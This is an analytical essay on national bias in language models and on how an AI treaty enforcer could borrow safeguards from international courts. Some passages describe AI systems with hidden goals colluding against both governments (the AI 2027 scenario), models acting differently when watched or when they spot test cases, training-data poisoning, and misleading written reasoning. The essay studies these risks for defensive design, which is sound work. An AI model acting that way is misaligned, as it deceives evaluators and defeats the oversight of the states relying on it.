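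To find out which training stage matters most, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven downloadable models. Each model read short accounts of incidents between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. In one incident, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Bladon and Bent repeated each question with the countries in the opposite order, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably. They kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually reversed their choice when the question was reversed.

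Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model towards its developer's side. The three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved away from China. Only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly favouring China. Its base version gave China slightly less than even odds against other countries, and its post-trained version gave it odds of about 18 to 1.

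A split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the pattern across companies is weak evidence. The change in Qwen is much stronger evidence, because the two versions have the same pre-training. Bladon and Bent point out that a base model might still have preferences that a forced choice does not reveal. They also tested only small models, most of which are now old.

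When the researchers told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China shrank by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. France's Mistral favoured Bretherland most. Hiding real names is therefore not enough to remove the bias if other details suggest where a country is.

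### Subjects that Chinese models avoid

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated several DeepSeek models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that these models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" responses to politically sensitive questions as American models did. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party positions in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A later CAISI evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

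Newer models have since replaced all of these. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so it was assessing a rival country's products, a little like a judge whose own country is a party to the case. Its score counts agreement with only one government's positions, so a fair comparison of the two countries' models would also have to count agreement with misleading American positions.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used a more careful design, changing only the country in each request. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse requests that involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. This suggests that the restrictions follow the state's fear of collective action more than its dislike of criticism. The experiments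 cannot show at which stage the restrictions entered, but filters in companies' own apps cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap appears in models that people can download and run themselves.

Another 2026 test, *InfoOps Bench*, measured how readily 19 models would help with 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. For ten of the models, the rate of help was less than 10 percentage points lower than for other political claims. Political censorship partly explained the low scores of two Chinese companies' models. Claude Opus 5, an American model, helped with 83% of the China-critical claims but only 70% of the harmless ones, which the study attributes to general caution about politics.

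### The same question in different languages

Asking a model the same question in several languages can reveal whether it favours one side, without mentioning the user's country. Chupilkin did this with three recent American models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each rated its agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times in each of 112 languages. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100.

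The balance favoured Ukraine in every language. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Among 41 donor countries, those whose official languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers had generally given Ukraine more aid for their size, with a correlation of −0.71. In 35 countries with opinion polls, the answers also followed public views of Russia, though less closely (0.57).

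All three models come from American companies, so a single developer's product can lean by different amounts depending on the language of the question. The study does not establish why. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda enters the training text of many languages, but did not trace any. The models may also understand some languages poorly, which would move their scores toward the middle and look like sympathy for Russia. The balance closest to zero, −27, was in Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic.

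Territorial disputes suit this kind of test because the claimants often speak different languages. The Taiwan study asked its questions in two languages and recorded refusals and evasive answers. If a model assigns a territory to different states in different languages, at least one answer must be wrong or slanted. Consistent answers do not prove that a model is neutral, because it may have the same slant in both languages.

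In an older paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of language from the effect of the developer. They asked 19 models, none of them current, to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the UN, then asked the same model to rate how favourable each description was. This is closer to normal use than a questionnaire, since nobody asks the model for its opinion directly. Both the language and the region of the developer affected the results. Compared with Chinese models answering in Chinese, American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Buyl and colleagues deliberately did not say which models were neutral, and their method could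 not have shown this because it only compares models with one another.

### Rival accounts of the same event

A more direct method is to give a model two national accounts of an event and ask which is correct. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, did this for 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. The models could also answer that both accounts were equally correct or that both were wrong. For events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time and Russia's GigaChat-Max chose it 71% of the time. China's Qwen 2.5 chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%, and most often called them equally correct. For events involving the United States and the Soviet Union, GigaChat-Max chose the American account 64% of the time.

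A Russian model preferred the American account of the Cold War, which suggests that models don't simply favour the country that built them. Its developers probably trained it on much the same Western text as everyone else. The sample is small, though. It included only 14 events between the United States and China, and the researchers asked a model about each one three times. Choosing the American account is also not in itself evidence of bias, because that account may be the more accurate one, just as a judge who votes for the home state may be right.

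Salnikov and colleagues also told the models to avoid bias and stereotypes, which made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account went from 81% to 83%. When a one-sentence instruction told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account between 93% and 100% of the time. That made them at least as partisan as ICJ party judges, who vote for their own state 90% of the time. Whoever writes a model's instructions could therefore matter more than where its developer is based.

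### Swapping the names

The name-swap test is the closest equivalent to comparing party and non-party judges, because both hold the case constant. Researchers give a model the same case twice, with the countries' names exchanged the second time, and check whether the answer changes. They don't need to know the correct answer, since an unbiased model should treat both versions alike.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven American, European and Chinese models on 5,600 such pairs. Experts in international law helped write the scenarios, which describe war crimes, genocide, aggression and other breaches. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue for one side. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers and scored the difference from 0 to 15. Half of the country pairs were rivals such as Russia and Ukraine.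 The other half were controls, either uncontested pairs such as France and Germany or invented countries.

The controls matter because a model's answers vary even when nothing important has changed. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of a scenario and kept the countries the same, the two answers still differed by about 2.5 points. All seven models were less even-handed with rivals than with the controls. The gap was smallest for Google's Gemma-4-31B, at 0.5 points, and largest for Qwen3.5-122B, at 2.1. The two Qwen models were 1.6 and 2.4 points more uneven in scenarios involving China than on their other rival pairs. The third Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.7, showed no such increase.

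Some of this unevenness arose because models rejected the facts of a scenario for one country but accepted them for the other. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22% of the rival pairs. In one published example, Saudi Arabia drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building and kills 106 Yemeni civilians. The larger Qwen model accepted this, but when the names were exchanged, it added that Yemen's forces do not have such bombs. That is a reasonable remark about the real world, but it casts doubt on the evidence against only one of the two states. A name-swap test detects the difference but does not show whether prejudice or knowledge caused it.

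The result can also depend on which model scores the answers. Across all seven models, Claude scored the answers as favouring the United States over China in 154 pairs and China in 48. Abboud and colleagues then hid the countries' names from Claude on a small sample, and China's share of the pairs scored as favouring one side rose from 21% to 46%. Much of the apparent lean towards the United States may therefore have come from Claude, itself an American model, though hiding the names also removed facts that a fair scorer might use.

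*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, in settings from office politics to government. The researchers swapped the nationalities of the user and of the person or group the request would affect. When a request would take power from somebody without the user gaining any, the models refused less often if the target was on the American side. They also refused Americans less often than others when the request was to gain power at nobody's expense. The direction was the same for American and Chinese models, and Martorell and colleagues found no sign that it depended on the developer's country. The effects were small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two sides.

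The models also refused much more in some languages than in others, but the pattern differed from model to model, and the differences largely cancelled out across the 24 models. If a single model judged a state's case, the state could not assume that this model's differences between languages would cancel out.

An AI model can rate the same policy differently depending on which government supports it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two dull policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100. For each policy, the prompts differed only in which government supported it. The table shows the average scores. For the last row, DeepSeek also had to give a short reason.

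| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, giving a reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek appeared even-handed when it gave only scores. When it also had to explain them, it scored China and Russia lower, as the American models did, and wrote that Chinese support might raise concerns about data sharing. Asking for explanations made Gemini less harsh towards both countries. Courts give reasons partly so that others can check their decisions, but asking a model for reasons can change its decision.

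*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment, also found a Chinese model marking China down. Four models agreed less with a statement when its author was supposedly a person from China. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6% overall and about 24% for statements on politics and international relations. The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The later experiment could not rule out that a lower score for a cyber system that Russia supports was a sensible judgment of risk. But an enforcer would have to state that it was making such a judgment, and some of the models gave only a number.

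### Voting at the United Nations

Political scientists use states' votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate each state's political position, called its ideal point, so the votes can serve as an external benchmark for AI models. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions from 1946 to 2025, asked each to support, oppose or abstain based only on the substance, and placed the models on the same scale as the states. The distances in the table are averages for 2001 to 2025.

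| Model | Resolutions supported | Nearest permanent member of the Security Council | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 |
| Gemini | 88.5% | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | France (0.41) | 1.46 |

The three American models' positions were close to Russia's and far from those of the United States, and the Chinese model was the closest to the United States. The texts suggest this is because resolutions tend to state attractive principles, not because the American models favour Russia. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. A government may vote against such a text because of a clause on trade or money, or because it dislikes who proposed it, but a model that reads only the text will tend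 to agree with the principle.

Votes are a poor measure of loyalty, partly because a model that supports most resolutions will agree with any state that usually votes yes. By raw agreement, the three American models were closest to China, which supports 85% of these resolutions, and not to Russia. The ideal-point method partly corrects for this by giving more weight to resolutions that divide states, but neither measure is evidence of whom a model would favour in a dispute.

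Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, define bias as the gap between a country's actual voting record in the Security Council and a model's picture of it. They asked four models, from the United States, France and China, which of two permanent members was more uncooperative in each of the Council's eight functions. In six of the eight, every model, including China's own Qwen, singled out China more than its votes seemed to warrant. All four also predicted that France, Britain and the United States would support draft resolutions more often than they had.

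The benchmark's results depend heavily on what it treats as neutral. Choi and colleagues give a vote in favour half a point, an abstention nothing and a vote against minus one, so a country scores higher by abstaining than by voting against. In another test, they told the models that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had in fact passed, and asked them to guess which member. Mistral named Russia for 584 of about 650 resolutions. The researchers count this as bias because nobody had cast a veto, but Moscow has cast more vetoes than any other member, so a well-informed person might make the same guess.

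The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested earlier models on foreign policy scenarios and found that they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. This pattern does not clearly favour any country. The models may have predicted more aggression from Western states, or treated those states as better able to bear the consequences.

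### Applying the law to a case

An enforcer would have to apply a text to facts, which few of these tests ask a model to do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) comes closer. Eric Posner, who had earlier studied national bias at the ICJ, and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed or departed from precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question.

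GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, whereas the federal judges were swayed by sympathy and paid little attention to precedent. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it behave more like the judges, but this did not work. It is debatable whether the model's behaviour is a strength, since the judges' behaviour could be a human failing or a kind of wisdom, as the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* notes. Posner and Saran think that AI should support judges and not replace them. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

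The experiment varied sympathy and precedent, so it did not test for national bias. When Salnikov and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, it strongly preferred American accounts of history. Resistance to sympathy may be useful under an agreement between rival states, since a government's lawyers will try to present their country as the injured party. But a model that resists sympathy might well still favour one country's version of events.

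There is some evidence that a model's national bias shrinks when the facts and the law are fixed in advance. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to accept the scenario as given, the three Chinese models in the study became more even-handed, the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 0.6 points and MiniMax by 0.4. The instruction removed about half of the larger gap between Qwen3.5-122B's treatment of rivals and of the controls. The other four models hardly changed.

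Naming the law did not make the models consistent, however. In that study, Gemma and both OpenAI models gave their most uneven answers when classifying an act under international law, the task most like a court's. In one scenario, a state's army abducts about 3,500 children from a neighbouring country and forces them to fight. Mistral's model raised the possibility that this was genocide as well as a war crime when the army was Azerbaijan's and the children Armenian, but did not mention genocide when the army was Armenia's.

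## What an AI enforcer trained mainly by one nation could borrow

If a company in one country trained the AI that judges compliance with a treaty, the other parties would be like a state in a court where only its opponent has a judge of its own nationality. International courts have dealt with that situation for about a century, so their remedies are an obvious place to look for ways to make an AI enforcer acceptable.

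Suppose several states agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. An AI enforcer would read the evidence, such as chip records, electricity use and satellite images, and judge whether a state had gone over the limit. It might also apply the penalty, perhaps by switching off some of that state's chips. The ICJ cannot carry out its own rulings, so a losing government has time to complain, negotiate or refuse. It would lose that time if the same AI both judged the case and applied the penalty.

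### Proposals for an AI enforcer

Nobody has built such a system for states, but several people have proposed or imagined one. The best-known version is in AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, the United States and China are in an arms race, and both rely on AI systems far more capable than people. The two systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be that both countries flourish, and each country replaces its own system with it. Neither has to trust the other, because a side that cheated when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the treaty-bound 30% of its own machines as well as all of its rival's.

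According to *AI 2027*, nobody can build such an enforcer today, but it will be easy once developers can reliably make very capable systems follow written rules. In the story, developers have not managed that, and the deal is a sham. The American and Chinese systems both have goals that their governments never intended, and the compromise serves those goals. Consensus-1 inherits these goals and has no rival to stop it. Balancing two appointees works only if each leans towards the side that appointed it, so it fails when the two share an interest against both sides.

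*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative forum post, explains why rival states might want an enforcer. They would often prefer a deal to an arms race, but a state that disarms cannot be sure that the others will keep their promises. Inside a country, courts and police punish people who break contracts, but no comparable authority exists above the great powers. An AI system that kept to fixed rules could fill this gap. The post suggests that the two sides' systems could train a successor together or inspect each other's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The two sides could also hold the weights in joint custody. The post concedes that inspecting weights does not reveal how a model will behave and that someone could sabotage a jointly trained successor, but argues that states need only prefer the deal to the alternative.

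Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) make a more modest proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*. Each state would keep its own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents would obey the state's orders unless an order broke a particular treaty. Each agent would judge only its own conduct, and its reading of the treaty would bind nobody else. A human tribunal could settle disputed points. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the proposal for assuming that an AI agent can reflect on a legal question and then refuse an unlawful order. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that current agents are too unreliable for this role.

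Maas and Olasunkanmi also describe a problem much like national bias. When a treaty allows several readings, a neutral judge looks for the best one, while a government's lawyer picks a defensible one that suits the government. They doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored national interests, so two states' agents might read the same sentence differently, each in favour of its own side.

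Other proposals need less judgment from a machine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that could prove to other states that their owner is keeping to agreed rules, or could enforce the rules directly. If the chips only provided proof, other states would respond to a violation, probably by ceasing to comply too. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports a later plan in which each country would regulate its own companies and could check the others, with no global regulator. If the deal collapsed, a rival could use kill switches to destroy the computing power that a country had added since signing. This plan avoids the question of who trains the enforcer, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as a violation.

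### An AI arbitrator already in use

Private disputes already have an AI arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced it in September 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. They trained the system on the reasoning in their past awards and calibrated it with human arbitrators. Gorer (2026) writes in *AI Arbitration* that the system reviews the submissions, extracts the issues and drafts an award for review. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that both parties must agree to use it and that a human checks its output.

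AAA-ICDR's system requires consent, as the ICJ does, but does not yet deal with nationality. AAA-ICDR limited it to cases with two parties and left cross-border elements and cultural nuances for later. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that parties to international arbitration should manage the risks of such tools. If two builders use the system to settle a dispute over an invoice, a court can enforce the award or sometimes set it aside, but states would have no such court above their enforcer.

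*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how cheap AI arbitration could cover many more kinds of dispute, with appeals to humans for those who pay. Forethought thinks the neutrality this would need is out of reach today. It suggests starting with trials in which an AI system reaches its own conclusion alongside a normal arbitration, while human arbitrators decide the case. States could run similar trials alongside a treaty tribunal at little risk.

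### A second model for the other side

The equivalent of a judge ad hoc would be a second model, nominated by the state that did not build the first. Suppose that when the law and the facts give no clear answer, the first model favours State A 60% of the time and the second favours State B 60% of the time. They would agree on A in 24% of these cases (0.6 × 0.4) and on B in another 24%. In the remaining 52%, a third judge would have to decide, as the neutral judge often did at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. State A would win half of all these cases if the third judge were even-handed, but about 55% (0.24 + 0.52 × 0.6) if it shared the first model's lean.

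Many states would have no model of their own to nominate. Anthropic, an American AI developer that favours keeping the United States ahead, points out that American companies develop the most capable chips for training models and that the US government restricts China's supply. If even China struggles to get chips, Kenya and Ecuador are unlikely to be able to train a leading model. They could nominate a foreign one, much as most states now choose foreigners as judges ad hoc. But if a state's dispute were with the United States or China, its opponent would be one of the two countries with the best models.

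It would be much easier for a weak state to get an advocate. Salnikov and colleagues used a one-sentence instruction to make models take China's side almost every time. A government could give a model a similar instruction and have it search the evidence for anything in that government's favour. Such a model would be a bad judge, but it could make sure that the bench appreciates every argument for one side, as Elihu Lauterpacht thought a judge ad hoc should.

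The advocate would not need a vote to put an overlooked document in front of the model that decides the case. One objection to the non-voting assessors Loder proposed in 1920 was that they would rank below the elected judges, but models have no rank. Governments might still insist on a vote. The advocate also could not change the deciding model's bias, whatever its instructions.

### Five models and a toss-up

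The AI equivalent of the mixed bench in Article 9 would be a panel of models from different countries. Whether such a panel is fairer than a single model depends on which way its members are biased.

A panel that decides by majority strengthens a tendency its members share. If five models each have a 60% chance of favouring State A in a toss-up, and they vote independently, A wins 68% of the time. With fifteen such models, as many as the ICJ has elected judges, A would win 79% of the time. The same arithmetic explains why jurors who are each right 60% of the time do better as a group.

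| Panel | A's chance of winning a toss-up |
|---|---|
| One model that leans towards A | 60% |
| Five copies of it that always give the same answer | 60% |
| Five models that lean towards A and vote independently | 68% |
| Three that lean towards A and two towards B | 54% |
| Two that lean each way and one even-handed | 50% |

The copies in the second row add nothing because they all vote the same way. Copies whose answers vary at random from run to run would make the outcome worse, since they would behave like the independent models in the third row. Only the last panel is fair, because its models have opposing leans, and adding models helps only in that case.

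A panel with one model per country would not necessarily have opposing leans, since some Russian and Chinese models have favoured Western positions. States would do better to choose models by measured lean than by the developer's country. They could measure a model's lean before choosing it, which nobody can do for a candidate in a UN election. But a model's lean varies with the subject and the language of the question, so a panel balanced for a dispute over Taiwan could be lopsided for one over Ukraine.

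### Models that are wrong together

The models' votes would probably not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

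Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after controlling for other features. Replacing one company's model with a competitor's therefore makes a panel only slightly more varied. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for states, which would want the most accurate models to judge them.

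*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a later study and the closest of these tests to a court's work, supports the same conclusion. When several models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

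An enforcer would also have to estimate uncertain facts, such as whether a building contains an undeclared data centre. Forecasting is a similar task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. All three models are American, so the test does not show how much adding a Chinese or French model would help.

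*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for variety in how developers produced their models. It put each question to each model five times, counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, and found that differences in how the models were produced helped to predict this. Nationality is a poor guide to such differences. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, in this case training their models on the answers of an American model. Where that has happened, a Chinese and an American model on the same panel might not judge independently.

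Models can share an error without sharing a lean. If they all misread a clause in the same way, the mistake might hurt A in one case and B in the next. The danger for a treaty is an error with a common source that consistently favours one side, as could happen if most of the training text about a conflict came from one side's press. Suppose that in half of all toss-ups, such an error leads all five models on the balanced panel to the same answer, and that this answer favours A 60% of the time. A's chance is then 55%, even though the panel looks balanced when the models vote separately.

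Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, is more hopeful about agreement between models. He imagines computer scientists from opposing political camps each training a model to predict events accurately, then looking inside it for what it represents as true. He expects the models to agree, and he thinks people would be convinced by this, just as they are when scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs.

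His argument works best for facts that events can later confirm. Rival scientists' agreement about dinosaurs is persuasive because they can all check their claims against the same fossils. Two models that agree on what a treaty means by "peaceful purposes" may have nothing to check their reading against except the text they both learned from. Even on factual questions, the findings about shared errors mean that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and states would need to know how each model was trained before relying on that agreement.

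### A model from outside the dispute

The AI version of the WTO's bar on nationals would be to use a model from a third country. This is easy in a dispute between Ghana and Peru, where an American or Chinese model might do. In a dispute between the United States and China, the rule would exclude the countries with the strongest models, so the parties would have to accept a less capable but more neutral judge.

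A model's nationality is also hard to determine. A Swiss company might take a Chinese model that anyone can download, train it further on American data and hire Kenyans to rate its answers. Philip Morris could choose which of its nationalities to sue under, and a developer could do something similar by opening an office in Geneva. Public records would not always help. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the models.

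A more useful rule would exclude a model if any party, or any company under a party's law, had trained it or a model it was derived from. To apply this rule, states would need the developers' training records, which companies guard closely. The rule would still not make the remaining models neutral, because a third country's model may have been trained mostly on one party's newspapers.

### One ruling or several

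Secret votes can protect judges' careers. With AI models, they would protect the developers, whose governments can threaten their contracts and licences. If a panel published each model's vote, Washington or Beijing would know which of its companies' models had ruled against it. A single joint ruling, like those of the EU's Court of Justice, would hide the votes, but it would also hide the models' national biases.

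Another solution is to freeze the model. If the states held its weights in joint custody for a fixed term, neither the developer nor the government could change it after an unwelcome ruling, so the states could safely publish its votes. The pressure would then shift to the next version. Replacing a model is rather like reappointing a judge, and a company that wanted to please its government could train the successor to be more obliging. The nearest equivalent of Strasbourg's non-renewable terms would be to choose each new model by competition, with no preference for the old developer.

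A frozen model would fall behind the law, because the general rules for interpreting treaties require a judge to take account of what the parties have agreed since signing. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that an AI agent would need either frequent retraining or a database of such agreements. A frozen enforcer would need the database, and the parties would have to agree on its contents.

Publishing the enforcer's weights would be risky. Critics cited by Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that small changes in wording can lead a model to give the answer a user wants. A party with its own copy of the enforcer could privately test thousands of versions of its pleading and file the one that won, whereas lawyers in The Hague can't test theirs on an exact copy of the judges.

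An AI enforcer's published reasons would also be less useful than a judge's. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a very capable system could justify a flawed interpretation so skilfully that human lawyers would not notice the flaw.

### An enforcer without a bench

All of these remedies except exclusion assume that several judges sit together, but Consensus-1 decides alone. Its makers balance the two countries inside one system during training, so afterwards nobody can count votes or see which country had more influence. If the joint model leaned towards the United States, no dissent would reveal it.

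A jointly built model might be worse than a national one for countries that had no part in the training. An American and a Chinese team would each watch for a lean towards the other, but neither would have much reason to look for a lean against Vietnam or Mexico. The model would resemble a tribunal with judges from both parties and no neutral ones, except that it would also rule on everyone else. Smaller states could ask for a share in the training and testing, but they would have less to bargain with than in 1920, when they had a majority in the League of Nations Assembly.

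Shulman wants rival groups to jointly test AI systems that might one day act as soldiers or police inside a country, and to approve the systems' governing principles by a large majority. He notes that election supervisors in the United States include both parties because "single-party referees" are not reliable. Applied to a treaty, his proposal would give states a say in the enforcer's purpose, even if only one or two of them could build it.

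### Rerunning the case

An AI model can easily decide the same dispute twice with no memory of its first decision, which a human judge cannot do, so the name-swap test could become part of the enforcer's procedure as well as a research method. The enforcer would decide every case once with the original names and once with the names swapped, and its ruling would stand only if the same conduct led to the same result both times. Shulman lists a similar rule, considering the case with the interested parties flipped, among the habits of good reasoning that developers could train into an AI system.

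Running a case again with the two states' names swapped reverses the effect of a model's national bias. In a toss-up, a model that favours state A 60% of the time will favour the state in B's position 60% of the time once that state is labelled A. If the two runs are independent, they will disagree as often as two models with opposite leans would. A weak state would get the benefit of a judge ad hoc without having to find one.

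Human judges could decide the cases where the two runs disagree. If the model were as partisan as an ICJ party judge and favoured A 90% of the time, 82% of toss-ups would go to human judges. A heavy lean would therefore make the enforcer slow and expensive but not partial, provided the lean depended only on the names and the human judges were even-handed.

States could also test a model on thousands of invented cases before appointing it. If the model favours one state in 60% of toss-ups, about 190 such cases give an 80% chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard. If it does so in 55%, the same chance requires about 780. Even 190 is more than the number of ICJ cases Oyarzabal counted, and no candidate for the Court has ever had to decide one as a test.

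Invented cases are better than old ones for testing an AI enforcer for national bias, because the model may have read the old judgments in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* faced the same problem, since the models seemed to already know the answers to some of its forecasting questions. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a human tribunal that would rule on hypothetical disputes in advance. Each party to the treaty could write some of these disputes to test for the bias it most feared. The rulings would be used to check the enforcer's decisions and would also clarify what the treaty means.

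### What the tests would miss

Swapping names works only if the two states could plausibly change places. If a case file describes a state with hundreds of nuclear warheads blockading an island, calling it Portugal won't hide its identity from the model, and the contradiction may itself change the answer. Removing the names has the same weakness, since rivers, weapons and dates identify a country almost as well as its name does. Someone could remove those details too, but the case may depend on some of them.

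Treaties can also give the parties different duties. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect treaties written for AI agents to be much longer than today's, with separate obligations for individual military bases, undersea cables or data centres. If a treaty allows one state 40 inspected sites and the other 25, swapping the states' names in a case also changes which limit applies. The enforcer would then be right to give different answers, and the test would no longer separate bias from a correct reading. To keep the test usable, drafters would have to give both parties the same duties, which rivals of unequal strength may not accept.

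A model could also pass every test and still be disloyal. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about agents that follow a treaty only while somebody is watching. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that deliberately hidden behaviour can stay dormant during evaluation and appear only in certain situations. Tests that use invented cases are particularly vulnerable, because a model that can tell invented disputes from real ones can treat them differently. The name-swap procedure is less vulnerable because the enforcer applies it to real cases, though the swapped copy may also look artificial.

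States would also need proof that the model they had tested was the one deciding their cases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced governments as the main threat to such agreements, and considers arrangements such as a data centre that both sides trust. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a certified third-party AI agent re-examine randomly chosen decisions. This would catch a swapped or altered model, but would be worse at catching ordinary mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

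A state that could not influence the enforcer directly might try to slant the evidence the enforcer reads, and none of these checks would help against that. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to get them into the training data of AI models. In tests, leading chatbots later repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could misrepresent how states had applied a treaty, and that practice counts in interpreting the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest restricting AI agents to an authenticated record of state practice, and the parties would have to agree on who keeps it.
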